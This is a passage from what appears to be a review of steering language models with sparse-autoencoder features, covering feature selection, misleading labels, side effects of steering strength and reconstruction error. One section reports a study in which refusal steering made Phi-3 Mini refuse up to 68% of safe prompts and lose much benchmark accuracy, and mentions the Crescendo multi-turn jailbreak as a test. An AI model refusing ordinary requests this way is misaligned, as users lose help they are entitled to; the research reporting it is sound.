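The researchers report a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but that figure is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. The new method's scores are 41%, 37% and 13% higher than the output score's results, or about 30% higher on average. The output score did better in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design. The researchers also used steering results to choose among the groups, so some of the advantage may come from having several attempts.

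Δ measures how much a feature changes the model's next prediction, regardless of what concept the feature is supposed to represent. Selecting features by such a crude measure still helps, which suggests that many features in the unselected sample scored poorly because they hardly affected the output.

After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering almost disappeared (τ = 0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.22). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. This goes further than their evidence, because the interpretability score still describes the whole SAE, while the steering score describes only the selected features. The result shows that an SAE's average interpretability poorly predicts how well its best features steer. Those features may still be easy to interpret, and a clear label may still help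 when choosing between two features of the same SAE.

### Labels that cover only part of a feature's effect

Even a feature with a strong effect can have a misleading label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that researchers often check a label by steering one feature at one typical strength, which can miss much of what the feature does. They propose a grid of tests that varies the strength and compares a single feature with several features together and with random directions of similar size.

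One feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". But turning the feature either up or down made disclaimers less common. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained one. Turning the feature down reduced this to 72.9% and then 3.1%, as the label would suggest, but turning it up also reduced it, to 34.4% and then 0%. At the strength that gave 34.4%, the model began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection".

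Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes when the feature is normally active, not a causal direction that increases or decreases the labelled behaviour. However, most of the contemplative answers were poor text. Only 12 of 96 had enough variety and no repeated five-word sequence, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for endless loops flagged none of the contemplative answers.

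A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Turning it down reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%, so the answers that still contained disclaimers also used that voice. The text remained about as varied as normal. This is weaker evidence against the label, because turning down a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers. However, the shift to "we" could not be predicted from the label.

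The researchers also found an effect that they could not see by steering one feature at a time. They took three Qwen features labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder at the cosmos, and asked the model for tomato soup recipes and other everyday instructions. Turning down any one of the features at moderate strength left the answers intact, but turning down all three sometimes kept a recipe's format and replaced its contents with meaningless codes. A user would have no reason to expect this from the features' labels. Across all the prompts, it happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the residual stream by a similar amount. Five other sets of three features never produced the codes in 360 answers, although they often damaged the text in other ways.

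How often labels fail in these ways is unknown. Another Qwen feature, labelled "humans creating art", behaved much as a user would hope. As its strength increased, the share of answers containing related vocabulary rose from 0% to 98.6%, then fell slightly at the top setting. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also screened 50 Qwen features for coherent switches from one behaviour to another and confirmed no further cases, but Qwen's text had often deteriorated at the strengths where a switch might appear. They also based their labels on their own prompts, and labels based on a broader range of text might have been more accurate.

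### One feature in many contexts

Labels and filters both treat a feature's effect as fixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. The method takes up to 64 contexts in which a feature is active, removes the feature in each one, and records the changes in the scores of all possible next tokens as a vector. If the feature's effect were fixed, these vectors would all point in roughly the same direction.

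The immediate change to the residual stream always lies along the decoder direction. But later layers combine this change with the rest of the context, so its effect on the output can differ between prompts. In the earlier formula, d stays the same while g changes.

Hoang and colleagues distinguish value-like features, which concern fixed information such as which country a city is in, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying an earlier word. Copying "apple" and copying "car" may use the same pointer-like feature but require different output words, so the feature can matter a great deal without having a constant effect on any particular word.

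For the first kind, the researchers searched automatically for features that would let them change a city's country in the model's answers without changing the city's other attributes. To find candidates for the second kind, they looked for features that were active in at least 90% of examples of tasks such as copying, applying invented rules and translating.

| Features | Number | One direction | A few dimensions | Other pattern | Diffuse | No pattern assigned |
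|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 74 | 159 |
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 12 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, top-k SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 11 | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 3 | 452 | 759 |

*How the effects of removing a feature vary across contexts, for features with enough data (Hoang and colleagues). A pointer-like feature counts once for each task in which it qualified.*

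Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. Between 14% and 36% had effects that stayed within a few dimensions, depending on the SAE. Removing a "France" feature might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" in another. Both changes make sense, but someone steering with the feature would need to know which to expect.

The pointer-like features were causally important as a group. Removing nine of them together from the top-k SAE cut accuracy on a task with invented labels from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. However, almost none of the pointer-like features provided a consistent direction for steering.

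The counts probably make single features look somewhat worse than they are. Most of the features were not assigned a pattern, and Hoang and colleagues warn against assuming that these features have diffuse effects. The search for value-like features initially selected 12,900 from one SAE, and it is unlikely that each of them represents a country. All the SAEs also came from layer 12 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B, which is earlier than the layers where Arad and colleagues found that high output scores were common. Removing a feature at its normal strength is also different from amplifying it far beyond that strength, which may make one effect dominate in every context.

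### Poor selection or the wrong training objective

One interpretation of these results is that SAEs contain features that control the model well, but researchers have been choosing the wrong ones. Another is that SAE training gives no reason to expect features to control the model.

Better feature selection raised scores in the experiments by Arad and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best choice. Similar features outside the top group could steer about as well, partly because an SAE may divide a concept among several features. Researchers may even be able to find suitable features without trying each one. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) used measurements that take little compute,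 such as a feature's decoder geometry and which other features are active alongside it, to forecast how consistent and contained its effect would be. These forecasts did better than ones based only on how often or how strongly the feature was active.

But the success of selection also fits the second interpretation. If researchers measure the effects of many directions and keep the best, the average effect will rise for almost any collection whose members differ. Hoang and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with frozen, random encoders and decoders performed about as well as trained ones at causal editing. If that result holds widely, researchers can learn little from a good score after selection about what SAE training contributed.

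The training loss also supports the second interpretation, because neither of its terms depends on the model's output. The loss rewards learning a feature for a direction that varies greatly between texts, even if that direction has no effect on later layers, and it may leave a direction that varies little in the reconstruction error, even if that direction affects later layers strongly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses toy models whose true features are known to illustrate that even when every learned direction matches a true feature, the match doesn't establish what an intervention will do. In one check, the learned direction matched but had the opposite sign, so steering with it had no measurable effect.

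Outside language models, *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports a direct test of 15 sparse dictionaries. Reconstruction quality didn't predict which would steer well. On average the dictionaries did worse than difference-in-means, and even the best did worse than principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. The study had only one steering target, so it is limited evidence about SAEs in general.

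Defenders of SAEs can reply that training shaped the model's residual stream, so information is unlikely to persist there unless some later computation uses it. A good description of the stream should therefore include directions that later computations use. The experiments partly support this. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified a feature associated with descriptions of AI capabilities in Llama 3.1 8B, the feature's vocabulary appeared in 50–80% of answers to unrelated requests, and the text remained as varied as normal. Amplifying an arbitrary direction would be very unlikely to have this effect.

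So SAEs contain some features that work for steering, and poor feature selection accounts for much of their low average scores. But the training objective better explains why researchers can't identify these features from their labels and have to test for them. Better selection also can't help with an operation such as copying, whose effect has to change with the prompt.

Some researchers have therefore changed the training objective. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a separate loss for steerability, which trains the decoder directions of a set of added concepts. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains features to predict the next layer's sparse code, so they must carry information about what the model does next. To show that a new objective helps, researchers would need to compare the resulting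 features with those of an ordinary SAE, selecting both sets by the same procedure. Otherwise, better selection could account for the gain.

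## Steering strength, side effects and unpredictability

Even when a feature controls its concept, the effect of steering depends on how strongly the feature is applied. Most of the steering scores described so far come from trying many strengths and keeping the best result. Weaker steering often has no effect, while stronger steering can damage unrelated abilities, sometimes even when the model's answers still read normally.

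### Why the effect depends on strength

In superposition, feature directions overlap, so steering along one also changes the activation's component along others. For example, the unit vectors d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. If a researcher adds 5d₁ to the residual stream, the component along d₂ rises by 5 × 0.6 = 3. A later layer that reads d₂ then responds as if the concept d₂ represents were present, even though the text has nothing to do with it.

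Small false readings may do no harm. If the later layer responds only to readings of at least 1, adding d₁ once raises the reading by 0.6 and causes no side effect, but adding it twice raises it to 1.2 and causes one. In a real model, the steered direction overlaps slightly with many others. Suppose it overlaps by 0.05 with each of 1,000 directions, each with a threshold of 0.5. At strength 9, the false readings are all 0.45 and there are no side effects, but at strength 11 they are 0.55 and all 1,000 cross the threshold. Real overlaps and thresholds vary, so the change would be less sudden, but the damage can still grow much faster than the strength.

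For small pushes, the earlier approximation α(d·g) also applies to a later feature, with g describing that feature instead of the output. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* uses it to describe the spread of side effects as the number of later features whose change exceeds a threshold. While the approximation holds, raising α can increase this number but not reduce it.

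Large pushes also weaken what was already in the residual stream. Transformer layers usually rescale the stream to a standard length before they read it. If the added vector is perpendicular to h and α times as long, rescaling shrinks the original content to

1 / √(1 + α²)

of its former size. That is 96% for α = 0.3, 71% for α = 1 and 32% for α = 3. At high strengths, the later layers therefore receive a faint version of everything else, including the user's question.

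The later layers also learned to process activations that fill only part of the available space. A clamp at ten times the normal maximum raises one feature without the related ones that are probably active with it in ordinary text, a combination that did not occur in training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes the usual activations as lying on or near a curved surface, or manifold, while steering moves them along a straight line. The paper assumes that the further steering moves activations from this surface, the less reliably the later layers can use them. That fits the observed decline, but it doesn't predict where the decline will begin for a particular feature.

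Even the number chosen for the strength has no fixed meaning. Adding a vector of length 20 doubles the scale of things where the residual stream has length 20, and is a 5% change where it has length 400. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that these lengths vary considerably with depth and between model families, and therefore uses a relative strength:

h′ = h + α‖h‖d

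where d has length 1. This makes the size of the push comparable between layers, but not its effect, because the later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Many studies use other units, such as a fixed activation value or a multiple of the feature's maximum, so a strength of 5 in one study can't be compared with a strength of 5 in another. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), which develops a theory of how the strength changes the next-token probabilities, describes current practice as ad hoc tuning.

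### Refusal steering in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues measured the side effects of steering strongly enough to be useful. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, to refuse dangerous requests more often. They asked it for a manual on making Molotov cocktails and collected the features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal, which came to fewer than 100. They then clamped candidate features to an activation of 12 on 250 test questions and kept the one that raised refusals most consistently. Because they chose the feature by its effect on the output, a misleading label can't explain any side effects.

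Their main test of refusal was Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, some disguised with a cover story. They also used Crescendo, an attack that leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns. The other three benchmarks are unrelated to refusal. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, TruthfulQA of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems. The researchers compared the feature with a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety, and with attention steering, which makes part of the model attend more to that prompt.

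| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Crescendo attacks that succeed | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 55.9 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 29.4 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 | 67.7 | 56.3 | 63.8 | 69.1 |
| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |

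*Results for Phi-3 Mini in per cent, with refusal rates from Wild Guard (O'Brien and colleagues)*

Clamping the feature at 12 had the intended effect, raising refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 96% and cutting the success rate of Crescendo attacks from 56% to 33%. These improvements came on top of the heavy safety training Microsoft had already given the model.

But the feature seems to have made the model more likely to refuse both safe and unsafe requests, and it didn't make the model better at recognising danger. At a clamp value of 10, refusals rose by 32 percentage points for unsafe prompts and 35 points for safe ones. At 12, they rose by 38 and 62 points. The system prompt had a similar but smaller problem. However, it did worse than the feature on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous ("How can I kill a Python process?"). The model refused 55% of these questions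 with the system prompt and 46% with the feature clamped at 12.

The losses on the other benchmarks are harder to justify. Steering cut the model's MMLU accuracy from 69% to 36%, when guessing among the four options would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in any of the three benchmarks, so refusals don't explain the drop. Accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including mathematics, and the model picked option C far more often than the others. Its text stayed coherent overall, so someone reading a few answers could easily miss the loss of accuracy.

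The usable range was also narrow. In most cases, outputs began to change only when the clamp value exceeded about 10. Raising it from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by 5 points but lowered MMLU scores by 23 points and GSM8K scores by 34.

Accuracy also fell when the researchers amplified a feature unrelated to refusal, so added caution does not seem to be the only cause. The feature made Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy, and it could reduce accuracy even more than the refusal feature did. In one answer, the model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Amplifying a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B led to a milder form of the same trade-off. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 60% to 80% and refusals of safe prompts from 3% to 12%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%.

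Three features are still a small sample. The SAE for Phi-3 Mini had only 24,576 features, and the researchers placed it after the sixth layer because its training loss was lowest there, not because steering worked best there. A larger SAE in a later layer might have contained a more specific refusal feature. The researchers also suggest steering only when a separate classifier finds a prompt borderline. This would prevent damage to the answers to ordinary questions, but it wouldn't improve the steered answers, and the result would depend on the classifier.

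### The usable range in Claude 3 Sonnet

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported more hopeful results in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which followed up the company's demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature, by measuring social bias. According to Ronge and colleagues, the company tested 29 features and found that steering strengths between −5 and 5 had no significant effect on MMLU accuracy, although accuracy was highest without steering. Turning up a feature labelled "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered the model's score on a standard test of social bias.

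Ronge and colleagues object that accuracy may have held up in this "sweet spot" only because many of the features did very little at those strengths. The range is useful only if steering also has its intended effect there, which MMLU doesn't measure. Anthropic also reported effects that the feature labels didn't predict. Steering with features whose labels concerned discrimination affected answers about discrimination, but didn't reliably make them more or less biased.

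The two results from 2024 are compatible. The steering strengths are in different units, the models differ greatly in size, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately steered as strongly as was needed to change the behaviour, which on Phi-3 Mini was already strong enough to do damage.

### Layer, strength and context in Llama 3.1

Benchmark averages don't show what happens as a user changes the steering strength of a single feature. Ronge and colleagues' January 2026 replication gives examples from Llama 3.1 8B, which has public SAEs for all 32 layers.

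Steering with some features had the effect their labels suggest. Adding a coffee feature from layer 18 at strength 2 changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. At strength −2, the model no longer named coffee as the Brazilian crop that is part of a Swedish breakfast.

Other features sometimes produced a related answer instead of the expected one. The unsteered model named baseball as its favourite sport. A tennis feature from layer 16 changed the answer to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis only at strength 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5 and hot tea at 6, and the grammar began to fail at 8. A feature labelled as concerning pigeons and airborne topics made the model name the American robin, not the pigeon, at strengths 2, 5 and 10.

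The strength that works also differs between features. A strength of 2 was enough for the coffee feature, while a feature for regret and sadness was tested at 10 and one for hypothetical phrases ("would have") at 15. Steering in the early layers tended to make the output chaotic, steering in the late layers had little influence, and the middle layers gave the best compromise. Three features labelled "references to coffee", in layers 6, 19 and 29, affected the output differently.

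In these examples, one feature depended on context and another ignored it. The first, labelled as being about drinks such as wine and coffee, was active after "cup of" even when the next word was "poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. The second was active on the letters "coff" in any context. When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a prompt about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Using that feature to suppress talk of coffee would also have changed what the model writes about burials.

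These cases are limited evidence. Ronge and colleagues say that they picked the examples and lacked the resources for a representative test. They also had the model generate short continuations, with some randomness in word choice and a single fixed seed. In this setup, even a meaningless change to the activations could turn baseball into soccer, so that result doesn't show that the tennis feature promotes soccer. Repeating each prompt with many seeds would separate chance changes from real effects. The coffin case is more convincing because the feature's activity on other texts explains what steering did.

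### Losses in reasoning and coherence

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a small steering test on a newer model, Gemma 3 12B. They took the three features in layer 22 whose activity differed most between worked solutions to mathematics problems and ordinary web text, and added each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation on the solutions. If these features produced reasoning, the model should have solved more problems.

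| Feature | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| 1053 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| 578 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

*Accuracy of Gemma 3 12B in per cent (Ma and colleagues)*

None of the features helped, and two did serious harm. The paper's abstract mentions only "minimal changes", which poorly describes a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA. Guessing on this four-option multiple-choice test would score about 25%. This suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer, rather than simply reasoning badly.

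Ma and colleagues treat the steering test as a supplement and warn that steering performance is not a reliable sign of whether a feature encodes reasoning. Adding a word like "wait" to the prompt can raise scores on such benchmarks, so an improvement would have been weak evidence. A drop in accuracy is also weak evidence, because steering at this strength might lower accuracy whatever the feature represents. The test used only one strength and no random direction for comparison, so it shows that feature steering can be harmful here but leaves the cause unclear. Poor feature choice probably contributed, since many such features responded to a few typical words in their other experiments.

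Tools that choose the features and strengths automatically haven't removed the problem. The company Goodfire offered one called Auto Steer, which turns a request such as "be creative" into settings for several features. In a small, informal trial on two Llama models in early 2025, Auto Steer made answers noticeably less coherent than a plain instruction did, and sometimes the model repeated words such as "ideas" and "creative". Combining Auto Steer with the instruction strengthened the behaviour, but the answers were still less coherent. The trial used an early version of the tool, so it is weak evidence about what better software could do.

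### Training features to stay active for longer

Strong steering often makes a model repeat itself. One proposed explanation is that many SAE features represent a particular word or piece of grammar, so amplifying one at every token pushes the model to repeat it. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the training in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* so that some features track the topic of a passage instead.

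Their reasoning is that the subject usually stays the same from one token to the next, while grammar changes constantly. They reserve 20% of the features for the subject and add a term to the loss for them. Let z be the list of these features' activations at one token and s the similarity between two such lists. For each token, the added term is essentially

−log( exp(s with the previous token) / sum of exp(s) over the previous token and tokens from other texts )

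With only one other text, the term is log 2, about 0.69, if the list is equally similar to both tokens. It falls to about 0.37 if the similarity is 0.9 to the previous token and 0.1 to the other text. Training therefore favours features that stay constant within a passage and differ between passages. Without the comparison with other texts, features that never changed would do just as well.

Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with 30 features and had a larger language model judge whether the concept appeared and whether the text was coherent. For a given level of success, their features left the text more coherent than those of ordinary SAEs, including the best public one for the same model. Their features also took effect at lower strengths and ruined the output only at higher ones, while ordinary features needed precise tuning to have any effect without ruining it. The researchers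 suggest that steering a whole passage does less harm when the feature is one that is normally active for whole passages, because the model has processed something similar before.

This improves results on the third test from earlier, that the effect should grow smoothly with strength. It also shows that part of the narrow range comes from how SAEs are trained. The gain would not have shown up in the usual quality measures, because on Gemma the new SAE and its competitors explained about the same share of the variance (75–76%) and their automatic labels were equally accurate.

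It is still unknown whether temporal features pass the second test, on unrelated abilities. Coherent text doesn't settle this, because Phi-3 Mini still wrote coherently when its GSM8K score fell by more than half. Checking for that kind of damage would require running benchmarks such as MMLU on the steered model. The method also favours features that represent broad subjects, so it may help less with a behaviour like refusal, which can depend on a single decision at the start of an answer.

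### Forecasting side effects before steering

If some features cause fewer side effects than others, predicting which ones would save users from testing them all. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026), Evan Duan tested how well side effects can be predicted before steering, using 300 features in each of four models.

Duan measured the consistency and spread of every feature's effects. Consistency is the average similarity between a feature's effect in one context and its average effect over all contexts. It is close to 1 if steering always shifts the next-token scores in the same direction. Spread is the number of features in a later SAE that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the output. Without the division, a feature that does nothing would get the best possible score for spread.

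A simple statistical model then predicted both values from measurements taken before steering. To test these predictions, Duan steered on new text with the features predicted to be cleanest and messiest, choosing only from features that had not been used to fit the model.

| Model | Forecast of consistency | Forecast of spread | Consistency, clean / messy | Spread, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
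| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.17 / 0.21* | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.22 / 0.21* | 0.21 / 0.28 |

*Left: rank correlation between forecast and measurement, where 1 is perfect. The forecasts of spread are for the plain count of changed features, and those of consistency count opposite effects against a feature, which the measurements on the right do not. Right: averages for the features rated cleanest and messiest. An asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant (Duan).*

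The correlations are well above zero, so a feature's side effects can be partly predicted in advance. However, choosing features by these predictions improved both spread and consistency only in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. In Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the spread by about a quarter and left consistency unchanged, and in Gemma 2 2B, it cut the spread by only 4%.

The most informative property also changed from model to model. In GPT-2 small it was how closely a feature's decoder direction resembles those of other features, which fits the interference account, but in Llama it was the size of a feature's direct effect on the output words. A user with a new model would therefore have to steer with a few hundred features to fit the forecast before it could save her work on the rest.

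In the two larger models, even the features rated cleanest had a consistency of only around 0.2, so their effect in one context had little in common with their average effect. Hoang and colleagues found similar inconsistency when they removed features in different contexts. However, Duan used a strength of 1 in all four models, and the same strength can have a large effect in one model and a negligible effect in another. Very weak steering may well have less consistent effects than the strengths people use in practice. In GPT-2 small, the only model tested at several strengths, the forecast still identified features with more consistent effects at strength 2, but its advantage on spread had faded. The groups were also small, with 25 to 32 features each, and a shift in later SAE features is only a proxy for the losses a user would care about, such as wrong answers.

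### Whether the fault lies with SAEs or with steering

The arguments about interference, rescaling and unfamiliar activations don't depend on where the added vector comes from. Other kinds of steering have the same problems, as we would expect if these arguments are right.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied vectors computed from example prompts, without any SAE. All seven types of prompt produced vectors that worked on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended. Steering worked better when the examples' activation differences pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have the average (0.9, 0.3), which points close to both, while (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) have the average (0.1, 0.3), which represents neither well.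 Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent the behaviour by one coherent direction. No method of finding a single direction could fix that, with or without an SAE.

*Steering off Course* (2025) is the broadest test, covering up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It tested DoLa, function vectors and task vectors. DoLa contrasts a model's final predictions with those of an earlier layer, while function vectors and task vectors capture a task from examples in the prompt and insert it elsewhere. Earlier studies had reported success with each method on a handful of models, but in this larger set many models showed no improvement and some got worse. This is good evidence that results from a few models don't generalise, and nearly all the SAE results described here come from one to four models. It is weaker evidence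 about the cause of the SAE failures, because *Steering off Course* didn't test SAE features and DoLa doesn't add a concept vector.

Text also loses coherence at high steering strength with non-SAE vectors and in newer models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used non-SAE vectors to steer Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty and compassion. Uniform steering made the text less coherent as the strength rose, while more selective variants changed the activations much less. In the Phi-3 Mini experiment, attention steering lowered the MMLU score by 12 points without using the SAE, and O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which an ordinary refusal vector also degraded performance.

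Several remedies therefore work for any steering vector. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) introduces COAST, which uses the model's activations to estimate how much damage comes from disturbing each direction. COAST then looks for the least disruptive change that brings the residual stream to a chosen degree of alignment with the steering direction while keeping its length the same. This avoids the growth in length that makes rescaling harmful, but turning the residual stream vector still displaces some of its old content. Other methods vary the steering strength as the model generates its answer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) lists rules that steer only the first few tokens, let the strength decay as the answer gets longer, or adjust it according to how much steering changes the next-token probabilities.

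SAEs nevertheless add problems of their own. ReFT-r1 scored much higher than SAEs in AxBench, which shows how much the choice of direction matters. Temporal SAEs widened the usable range by changing only the features. Unlike vectors computed from examples, SAE features also come with the hope that a readable label would tell a user what to expect.

Sensitivity to strength and the risk of damage thus seem to come mostly from activation steering in general, though SAE features often make the trade-off worse and harder to predict. How much worse is still uncertain, because scores such as AxBench's combine the intended effect with fluency and don't measure lost knowledge. A direct test would be to steer one model to the same refusal rate with an SAE feature, a difference-in-means vector and a trained direction, then compare the losses on MMLU and GSM8K. O'Brien and colleagues compared their feature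 only with a system prompt and attention steering, so it is unclear how much of their benchmark losses came from the SAE and how much from steering itself.

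## What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Steering with an SAE feature can fail even when a researcher chooses a good feature and a sensible strength. The sum of the features doesn't fully reproduce the activation, so some of what the model computes isn't captured by any feature. A feature may also capture only part of the concept it is labeled with, so changing it leaves the rest of the concept in place.

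### The cost of replacing activations

The clamping procedure described earlier adds the reconstruction error e back after the edit. Some experiments omit the error and pass only the reconstruction to the next layer, which can worsen the model's performance even without steering.

One measure of the damage is the model's prediction loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the actual next token. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports how much this loss increases when a reconstruction replaces the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For SAEs with about 20 active features per token, the loss increased by 0.28 to 0.58, and the increase was smaller for larger dictionaries. This means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 24% to 44%.

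Researchers often convert such results into a score called loss recovered. As *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains, a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and replacing the activation with zeros scores 0:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The same SAEs recovered 92–96% of the loss. These scores look high because the baseline is very poor. Replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss by roughly 7.4 here, so each missing percentage point adds about 0.07 to the loss.

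The damage is easier to judge from benchmark scores. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) introduces a mixture-of-experts model and, for comparison, tests Gemma 2 2B with public SAEs of 65,000 features inserted. In one version, the SAE reconstructions replace the feed-forward (MLP) outputs, and in another they replace the residual stream.

| Test | Guessing | Unaltered | SAEs on MLP outputs | SAEs on residual stream |
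|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.25 | 0.432 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.25 | 0.651 | 0.473 | 0.259 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 0.25 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.259 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.50 | 0.792 | 0.723 | 0.506 |
| Average of all eight tests | 0.32 | 0.571 | 0.473 | 0.337 |

*Accuracy of Gemma 2 2B, as Park and colleagues measured it. The guessing scores follow from the number of answer options.*

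The model did little better than guessing when the SAEs were on the residual stream. It kept about 60% of its advantage over guessing when they were on the MLP outputs. Its average score in that setup, 0.473, was close to the 0.463 of an ordinary model with 770 million parameters that Park and colleagues trained on a twentieth as much text.

The difference between the two versions makes sense because an error in one layer's MLP output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact, while a residual-stream SAE has to rebuild all of it. The scores are probably low because SAEs were used in many layers at once. Replacing one layer usually lowers scores far less, and Park and colleagues describe reconstruction errors as cascading through the model. If each of 26 layers independently lost 5% of the useful information, only about 26% would be left.

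This kind of damage can look like a failure of steering. Park and colleagues also used SAE features to suppress one of 14 subjects at a time and measured accuracy in all 14. Business accuracy fell by 8 to 10 points whichever subject they suppressed, and chemistry accuracy didn't change even when they suppressed chemistry. The choice of features evidently mattered much less than running the model through an SAE, and Park and colleagues likewise blame incomplete reconstruction for the broad losses. A fairer comparison with their own model would have used an intervention that kept the SAE's reconstruction error.

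Many steering studies avoid this problem. Some add e back, while others, such as *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), use the SAE only to get decoder directions and add one of these to the model's own activation. In such studies, reconstruction error can't be why steering harms the model, but it can still limit control. The intervention leaves the error unchanged, so no feature can change anything in it that supports the behaviour.

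### What the error contains

How much this matters depends on what is in the error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) fitted a linear map to predict the error e from the activation h in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 activations. If an SAE hasn't learned a feature for some direction, the content in that direction ends up in e, and a linear map can predict it from h. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

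The part that the map can't predict, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, is harder to get rid of. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active features didn't change. They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAEs trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and had less interpretable features than those trained on the linear part, so the nonlinear part probably contains fewer concepts that a larger SAE would learn. Both parts still raised the model's prediction loss in proportion to their size.

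If this trend continues, larger dictionaries will shrink the error without eliminating it. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Searching for better feature activations while the model runs reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, but predicting part of that error from the SAEs of earlier layers reduced it more.

Earlier work on GPT-2 suggested that the error is also unusually harmful for its size, because replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than moving the activation equally far in a random direction. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed this, but the gap generally narrowed, by an amount that depended on the layer, when the random directions had the same statistical structure as real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also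 found that the model responded to reconstructions much as it did to real activations, with a small systematic shift. The main problem therefore seems to be how much of the activation is missing, rather than the error being unusually harmful for its size.

### Why steering vectors decompose badly

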